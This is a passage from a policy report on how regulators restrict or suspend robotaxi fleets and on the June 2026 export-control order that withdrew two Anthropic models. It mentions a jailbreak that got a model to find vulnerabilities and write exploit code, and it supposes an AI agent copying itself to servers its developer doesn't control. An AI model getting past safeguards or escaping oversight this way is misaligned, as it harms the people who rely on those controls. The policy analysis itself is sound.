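When a Waymo car gets in their way, firefighters' procedure is to try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This takes time and depends on someone at Waymo answering. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that Saturday, 58 percent more than average. Carroll told supervisors that city staff had become a "default roadside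 assistance" for Waymo, which she called untenable.

Emergency dispatchers had a similar problem with the hotline. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to it, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. City dispatchers handled about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, so they had little time to spare for waiting on Waymo.

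The two state agencies had legal power over Waymo, but neither used it to stop the fleet that evening. Both later said they were looking into the incident, and the DMV said it was working on rules for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Even with a suspension order, Waymo would still have had to move the stranded cars. But an agency that could see the queue of requests growing at 5 p.m. might have told Waymo to stop sending cars into the blackout area.

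The CPUC came closest to overseeing the whole chain of events, since it regulates both PG&E and paid robotaxi rides. But its powers are of little use while events are unfolding. It can order better maintenance at a substation or set tougher permit conditions for a fleet, and check later whether the companies complied.

### How the stoppage figures came out

The CPUC was already reviewing its robotaxi rules when the blackout happened. On January 6, 2026, Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason sent the companies questions, including how many Waymo cars had stopped, for how long and why. At a conference three days later, Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, said the company had given related information in confidence to the CPUC's enforcement staff and the DMV and couldn't share it publicly.

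Mason asked whether even the number alone was confidential. Stoddard said it was, because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 2026). Mason replied that the commission had not yet ruled on Waymo's trade secrecy claims. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported skeptical laughter in the audience. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance argued that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency should override any trade secrecy claim.

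Three weeks later, Waymo published the total anyway. It called this a voluntary disclosure that didn't waive its right to keep similar data secret, including the stoppage reports it files with the CPUC every quarter. The argument that the total would reveal a trade secret looks weak in hindsight, since Waymo also volunteered the number of cars in the area, which reveals more about how it uses its fleet.

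The city still lacked data on where each stop happened and how long it lasted. That data would show whether the cars had blocked fire stations, hospitals or bus routes, and the CPUC's staff may already have it. Waymo has also not disclosed how many of the 829 cars stopped at least once. SFCTA reported that at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when the company would have enough staff to respond faster.

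The city's own records are incomplete. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars that blocked the city's buses or trains, one of which was 41 minutes late. The agency thinks the true number of incidents was much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also said it couldn't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

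Waymo's and the city's figures sometimes differ because they count different things. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders took control of a car and moved it, while the city recorded at least four in which they relocated one. Investigators could probably resolve the discrepancy by comparing Waymo's logs with the dispatchers' records, but anyone other than Waymo and the state agencies would need Waymo's consent to do so.

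### Waymo's changes and the city's requests

Waymo told the CPUC that it had made two main changes: staff now get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as blacked out, which tells cars there to rely less on remote assistance. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told supervisors that the cars no longer need to ask about dark signals in a regionwide outage, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

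The second change addresses the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check that Waymo used to want in that situation. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks this is the right choice and that the cars could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the check. The cars safely crossed thousands of dark signals that day, which supports his view, but Waymo hasn't published how many of those crossings had help from remote staff.

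Waymo was more apologetic about its communication with the city. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, told the supervisors that the delay was unacceptable. He said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that the company now keeps a line of communication open for large-scale events. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency. These changes are harder to check than the software, because an outsider can't tell how many people would answer in the next emergency.

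In its CPUC filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its new rules. The city, by contrast, wanted the CPUC and DMV to require every robotaxi company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them in exercises. Companies would have to update the plan as they grew and, on request, give local authorities the number, length and location of stoppages. The city also asked the CPUC to reject claims that this data is confidential.

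These requests would give San Francisco better information and a part in planning, but no power to stop a fleet. The city said it wanted the state to make cooperation mandatory because companies work most closely with local agencies while they are waiting for a permit decision. Once Waymo has its permit, the city has much less leverage.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal vehicle safety agency, wants federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman would make companies prove they could handle an earthquake, which could block roads and cut mobile service at the same time. Both proposals go beyond fixing the response to dark traffic signals. In its public explanation of the December blackout, Waymo didn't address how much the cellular failures reported by Axios affected its cars.

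In San Francisco's next large failure, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there on November 18, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

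## Orders that restrict or suspend driverless fleets

California has twice used its permits to halt or limit a commercial robotaxi service, though no official ordered Waymo to stop during the San Francisco blackout. In October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo from freeways. Both companies complied and then stopped the same operations in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

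### Who holds which permit

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating on public roads outside a testing program. Most companies must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage. They must also submit a "safety case", a structured document that explains why the vehicles are safe and describes the evidence.

A deployment permit covers particular places, types of road and hours. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current rules, a company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared. This makes partial limits practical, because if the DMV bans a fleet from freeways, the company can treat them like any other place its cars aren't allowed to go.

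A robotaxi company also needs approval from the CPUC, which oversees passenger service. The DMV opened nearly all of Southern California to Waymo in November 2025, but the company still needed the CPUC's approval to carry riders in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A DMV suspension automatically suspends a company's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars, according to a footnote in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The CPUC can also suspend passenger service on its own.

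The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, doesn't license robotaxi fleets. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. Its main power is the recall. For a robotaxi this usually means a software update, and the cars may keep carrying passengers in the meantime.

California's cities don't issue permits for driverless cars, but they can use their ordinary powers over land. Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two lots because the lights and beeping bothered neighbors. That dispute was heading to court in April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*.

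| Body | What it controls | Strongest order | How quickly it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Testing and deployment in California | Suspend or revoke the permit | Immediately, if it finds an imminent hazard or false safety information |
| CPUC | Paid and unpaid passenger service in California | Suspend or revoke the passenger permit | Automatic after a DMV suspension, otherwise usually after its own proceeding |
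| NHTSA | Vehicle safety nationwide | Recall | Quickly if the company agrees, otherwise months or longer |
| City emergency officials | Emergency scenes | Directive to leave or avoid an area | Within minutes, for as long as the emergency lasts |

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

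Cruise spoke to all three regulators the next day and told none of them about the dragging. The video it showed the DMV ended when the car first stopped, according to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023). The DMV learned what happened next from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. A Cruise employee gave the CPUC a similarly incomplete account by phone. The CPUC learned on October 11 that the DMV was seeking a longer video, and received its own copy on October 19.

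NHTSA received the full video on the first day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and a later report didn't correct the omission. Cruise staff had tried to play the footage during a video call that morning, but technical problems kept the dragging from appearing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

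On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. The suspension had no end date, and requesting a hearing would not delay it. The police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit, so the DMV didn't depend entirely on Cruise to carry out the order. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

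The DMV's suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV issued it 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. Cruise's driverless cars kept operating until then.

Cruise soon halted driverless operations nationwide and fired nine executives, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation, and Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of conditions, including annual reports to prosecutors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

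Losing its permit cost Cruise far more than any of the fines. A company that can't operate has no revenue and, unlike a company that has paid a fine, still has to convince the regulator that it has fixed the problem.

The DMV had tried a milder measure in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. But this was a request, and the DMV's rules didn't clearly provide for partial limits. In joint comments, San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments welcomed a proposal to clarify that power (SFMTA, 2025).

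### The rules California adopted in 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and several of the most important provisions took effect on July 1. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, hours, speed, types of road and operation in bad weather, and can require a human in the car.

The regulator can restrict or suspend a driverless fleet through two procedures. Under the slower one, the company gets 30 days' notice, and if it asks for a hearing in time, the order normally can't take effect until the hearing has been held. Under the faster one, the order takes effect at once. The faster procedure is available for an "imminent hazard", misrepresented safety information, driving functions the company hadn't disclosed and cars under an open recall of their driving system. The company can get a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

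The rules also address the long waits that city dispatchers had on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. Companies must now staff a dedicated emergency line so that someone who can see what the car is doing answers within 30 seconds. An official at the car must be able to reach the company through it just as quickly. The staff who answer must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

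Local emergency officials in California can now send a geofencing directive, an electronic message that tells a driverless fleet to leave or avoid a marked area. The company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes of receiving the message, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. A robotaxi stuck behind a fire engine could therefore still be there an hour later, even though the company had met the two-minute deadline. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, saying that cars already inside the area "must exit". According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV changed the rule's wording after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the state law behind it.

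There is very little evidence on how the directives work in practice. Neither the DMV nor the companies appear to have published how many directives officials have sent since July, or how many cars left in time. The rules require quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and immobilized cars, but not on directives. Use may also have started slowly, because a company has 30 business days to give an emergency agency the information it needs to begin sending directives. An agency that asked on July 1 could have waited until mid-August. Earlier messages asking companies to avoid an area worked poorly in San Francisco, but no comparable rule backed them.

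Since July 1, police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fine, though news reports often call it a ticket. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV then investigates and can restrict or suspend the company's permit if it can't correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules. The notices give the DMV a record of bad driving that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report, which might have helped in the Cruise case.

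San Francisco wanted the DMV to keep its proposal for a signal on the outside of each car to show first responders that it was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The DMV dropped the proposal after the industry objected. In its comments, SFMTA argued that the change made emergency scenes more dangerous, and described a crash at which firefighters found several driverless cars stopped close to an overturned vehicle with injured people. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, called the rules a "clear, workable path", as quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

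### NHTSA's demand of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. It had recorded cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions, KJZZ (2026) reported. In vehicle safety engineering, that term usually means that a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation.

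The letter had less force than its deadline suggested. Some news reports called it a directive, but NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* calls it a "call to action". Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, noted that it specified no penalties. But NHTSA said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to act, which in practice would mean investigating a particular fault and pressing for a recall.

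NHTSA has more control over cars that don't meet federal standards, because they need an exemption. An exemption can carry conditions and NHTSA can end it, so it works rather like a permit. On July 30 NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years under a new oversight arrangement, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Waymo's cars have steering wheels and don't need an exemption.

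A bill in Congress would turn much of the July letter into law. Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act after incidents that included failures during power outages (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*). The bill would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and performance standards that the government could enforce. Mayor Daniel Lurie of San Francisco, which has one of the largest robotaxi fleets, appeared with Mullin to support it on July 28, after Waymo cars had stalled again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). California had put similar rules into force four weeks earlier.

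### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars drove past closed ramps and into construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later resumed service.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

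Waymo tightened its own limits on November 6 to keep its cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, three more of its cars drove through lanes road crews had coned off, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported. No one was hurt.

The DMV imposed the ban on November 11, six days after the Burlingame incident. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The 2026 rules list the same ground for an immediate restriction. The ban covers passenger rides and testing without a driver, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Its service on other streets, which the company puts at more than half a million trips a week, continued.

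Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, on the same day as a ban in California, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban became public only on November 17. Waymo then recalled about 4,500 cars, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since October 1.

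The DMV had some evidence that a milder response wouldn't work. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's fixes after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The fixes had seemed good enough for Waymo to resume service, so it is hard to rely on the company's judgment about when its cars are ready.

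The DMV could perhaps have gone further, because the rules let it immediately suspend cars under an open recall of their driving system, and the November recall covered roughly all of Waymo's fleet. But suspending every Waymo car in California over a freeway problem would have been hard to justify, since most of Waymo's trips don't need a freeway. The Teamsters union wants the state to revoke Waymo's license.

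Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon expert who had criticized Waymo's handling of the blackout, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He thought the ban would hurt Waymo most on airport trips, which are slow without freeways. That gives Waymo a strong incentive to satisfy the DMV, which has set no end date and will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban was still in force in late November, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

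### Fines for blocking emergency workers

California also introduced fines for driverless cars that block emergency responders when SB 1246 became law in the autumn of 2026. Before that, a police notice by itself carried no fine, and the DMV's next step was to restrict or suspend a permit, a cumbersome response to a single blocked ambulance. Fines should be easier to use in such cases, but they need to be large enough to matter to a company the size of Waymo. Firefighters will still depend on someone at the company answering the phone to get a stalled car moved.

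### One regulator or several

The Cruise and Waymo orders show that a permit works because one regulator can withdraw it. The DMV didn't need a judge, an emergency declaration, another agency's agreement or proof of when the cars would next hurt someone. Once it had acted, the companies had to show that their cars were safe. No emergency power over electricity or communications gives an official comparable power over a data center.

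The DMV has given only two such orders to commercial robotaxi services, however, and both went to well-known companies that wanted to keep doing business in California. Both came days or weeks after the incidents that prompted them, which is quick for a regulator but much too slow for an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when the important decisions had to be made within an hour or two. Geofencing directives are fast enough on paper, but they cover only a marked area and rely on the company's software and staff to work properly during the same emergency.

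The DMV also has to know what happened, and having several regulators helped in this case. Cruise gave each agency an incomplete account, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. If the DMV had been the only regulator, it might have taken much longer to find out.

Companies complain that having several regulators means following several sets of rules. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV's new reporting duties overlap with NHTSA's and with other state and local requirements, and that the CPUC's separate robotaxi rules haven't changed. It also thinks federal law might override some of the DMV's design requirements. The complaint is partly fair, because Waymo now has to report stopped cars every quarter to both the DMV and the CPUC. But for crashes, the DMV asks for the report that companies already send to NHTSA, so that should add little work.

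In July 2026 the federal Transportation Department asked Congress for a voluntary national program that could override state rules, to avoid "a patchwork of State laws". If this let companies in the program ignore the DMV's permits, it would remove the only power that has taken driverless fleets off American roads. NHTSA would then need a similar power to suspend fleets, which recalls don't provide.

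Cities provide the firefighters, dispatchers and traffic officers who deal with stalled driverless cars, but have no say over how many cars a company runs. In 2023 San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to set safety requirements before it allowed robotaxis to expand. The CPUC approved round-the-clock paid service that August anyway, and the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise about ten weeks later. City Attorney David Chiu then repeated the city's call to reverse the expansion (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

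The city's warnings had been reasonable, but that doesn't mean every city should have its own permit. Waymo serves dozens of cities in Los Angeles County alone, and a single trip can cross several of them. It would be better to give cities the state's data on stopped cars and a formal right to ask the DMV to limit a fleet, with a deadline for the DMV to answer. The DMV already has the power to impose such limits.

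Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local authorities more say before a driverless service starts. The national government authorizes self-driving vehicles, and a company behind each authorized vehicle is legally responsible for how it drives. Firms that run vehicles with nobody in charge inside also need an operator's license. If a company breaks the rules, the government can order changes, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. A separate permit covers passenger services, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority (Transport for London in the capital), a veto San Francisco has never had.

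The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. American prosecutors had to use a general law on falsifying records against Cruise. The British government planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026, but most of the system isn't due to take effect until the second half of 2027, so there is little enforcement to compare with California's.

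## The June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest AI models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department did not involve a court, a utility or a network operator. Approved US institutions began to regain access to one model on June 26, and the other returned to the public on July 1.

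### From release to withdrawal in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use Anthropic's models to find security flaws.

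At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This requirement covered foreign nationals living in the US, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Commerce Department threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

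The order restrained use of the two models but did not require a shutdown, since Americans could keep using them. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. A developer that sells only to businesses whose staff it can identify might have kept its American customers under the same order.

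### The government's reasons

According to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. Officials told the company verbally about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

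Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the administration had reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Sacks thought the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work.

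Anthropic disputed the danger. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic had a stake in that result, but the government doesn't appear to have published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. By Anthropic's account, researchers at that center tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it is hard to see why this gap justified withdrawing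 Fable 5 while other models with the same ability stayed on sale.

The government may have had other motives for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the US was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some observers saw the order as part of an older dispute. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order.

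### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an approved list. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if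 Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

| Period | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The general public, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow | The approved US institutions, with other partners to follow |

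The commitments resemble the conditions that California attaches to a robotaxi permit, except that California publishes its rules and applies them to every company.

### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to an earlier Anthropic model. No operator of a power grid, water system or transport network appears to have reported an interruption in service. Withdrawing a model that utilities had relied on in their control rooms for a year could be much more disruptive.

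The known losses were mostly in cybersecurity. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Project Glasswing had about 200 member organizations in 15 countries by late May, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that they kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview. That model had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, so members could continue much of their work.

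Infrastructure operators regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic described the institutions on the June 26 list as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government hasn't published how it chose them.

Foreign operators had to wait longer. European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". A European utility would lose the model whatever the order's motive, but Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order wasn't a deliberate move against Europe and may have reflected a legitimate security concern.

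American customers whose access the order hadn't restricted also lost the models. One of them, the legal-technology startup Legion, sued the government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to throw out the order and planned to seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

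### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells a particular company that it needs a license for something. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that new regulations usually need. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

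The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

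A more basic question is whether the department can control access to a model at all. Giving a foreigner a copy of the model's weights would probably be an export. But Fable 5's users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. The department said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests they didn't already cover it.

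The government could reply that remote access gives away part of the model, because a rival can train its own model on thousands of a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon is controlled technology, but that argument supports restricting particular answers better than it supports banning every foreign user.

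The objections look stronger, but Anthropic obeyed the letter despite disagreeing with it, and both models had been offline for 11 days by the time Legion sued. Like the Energy Department's coal plant orders, the letter took effect long before any court could rule on it.

If remote access counts as an export, the department might also be able to send such letters to cloud firms that sell access to other companies' models. That would give officials a power over infrastructure owners that the emergency laws on electricity and communications don't provide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that the order created uncertainty for cloud computing as well as AI.

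### The debate over licensing

Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal basis for the order, but he calls the letter "standardless." A developer couldn't tell from it how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. He also notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to control whether leading models are available.

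Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have a similar power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses, didn't have to approve letters imposing such orders.

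The public release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also delayed, though without a formal order. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Despite the disclaimer in the June executive order, the government now influences which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public does. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to the government's request knowing what had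 happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation rarely agrees with the liberal Center for American Progress about Trump, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a licensing regime that is voluntary only in name.

Kessler nearly confirmed this. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate with its voluntary framework for testing models before release, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

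There is a reasonable case for such a power. Conner accepts that the Anthropic order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider giving the president clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that security review before release is reasonable in principle. The department can also say that it acted within days of the release, settled the dispute in less than three weeks and got a fix for the jailbreak. Writing a new regulation would have taken much longer.

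None of this requires secret criteria. De Mooy notes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A similar threshold for hacking ability would be harder to define, but it would let developers know roughly when to expect a letter. California's rules for suspending a robotaxi fleet list the grounds for suspension and give the company a right to a prompt hearing, and Anthropic had neither protection. Several bills in Congress would set a standard for AI models.

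### What the order couldn't reach

The shutdown was quick because Anthropic controlled access to both models and was willing to obey. Officials didn't need to know which data centers the models were running in. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and had to restore it there afterwards, so the order worked even when customers got the model through another company.

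The order wouldn't have worked on a model whose weights were already public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that nobody can practically contain such a model once people have downloaded it. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue for similar reasons that export controls can't stop the spread of the most capable AI.

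Anthropic also had strong reasons to comply. It is based in San Francisco, has government customers and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A threat of prosecution would have much less effect on a developer abroad or a criminal group with stolen model weights. Even a cooperative developer might be unable to stop an AI agent that had copied itself to servers the developer didn't control.

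The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to keep running both models internally. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous even when only its developer uses it. They would be little use against the insurer's claims agent if only Americans used it, and a robotaxi ride in Phoenix would be very hard to classify as an export.

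## Scenario studies of stopping an AI agent nobody controls

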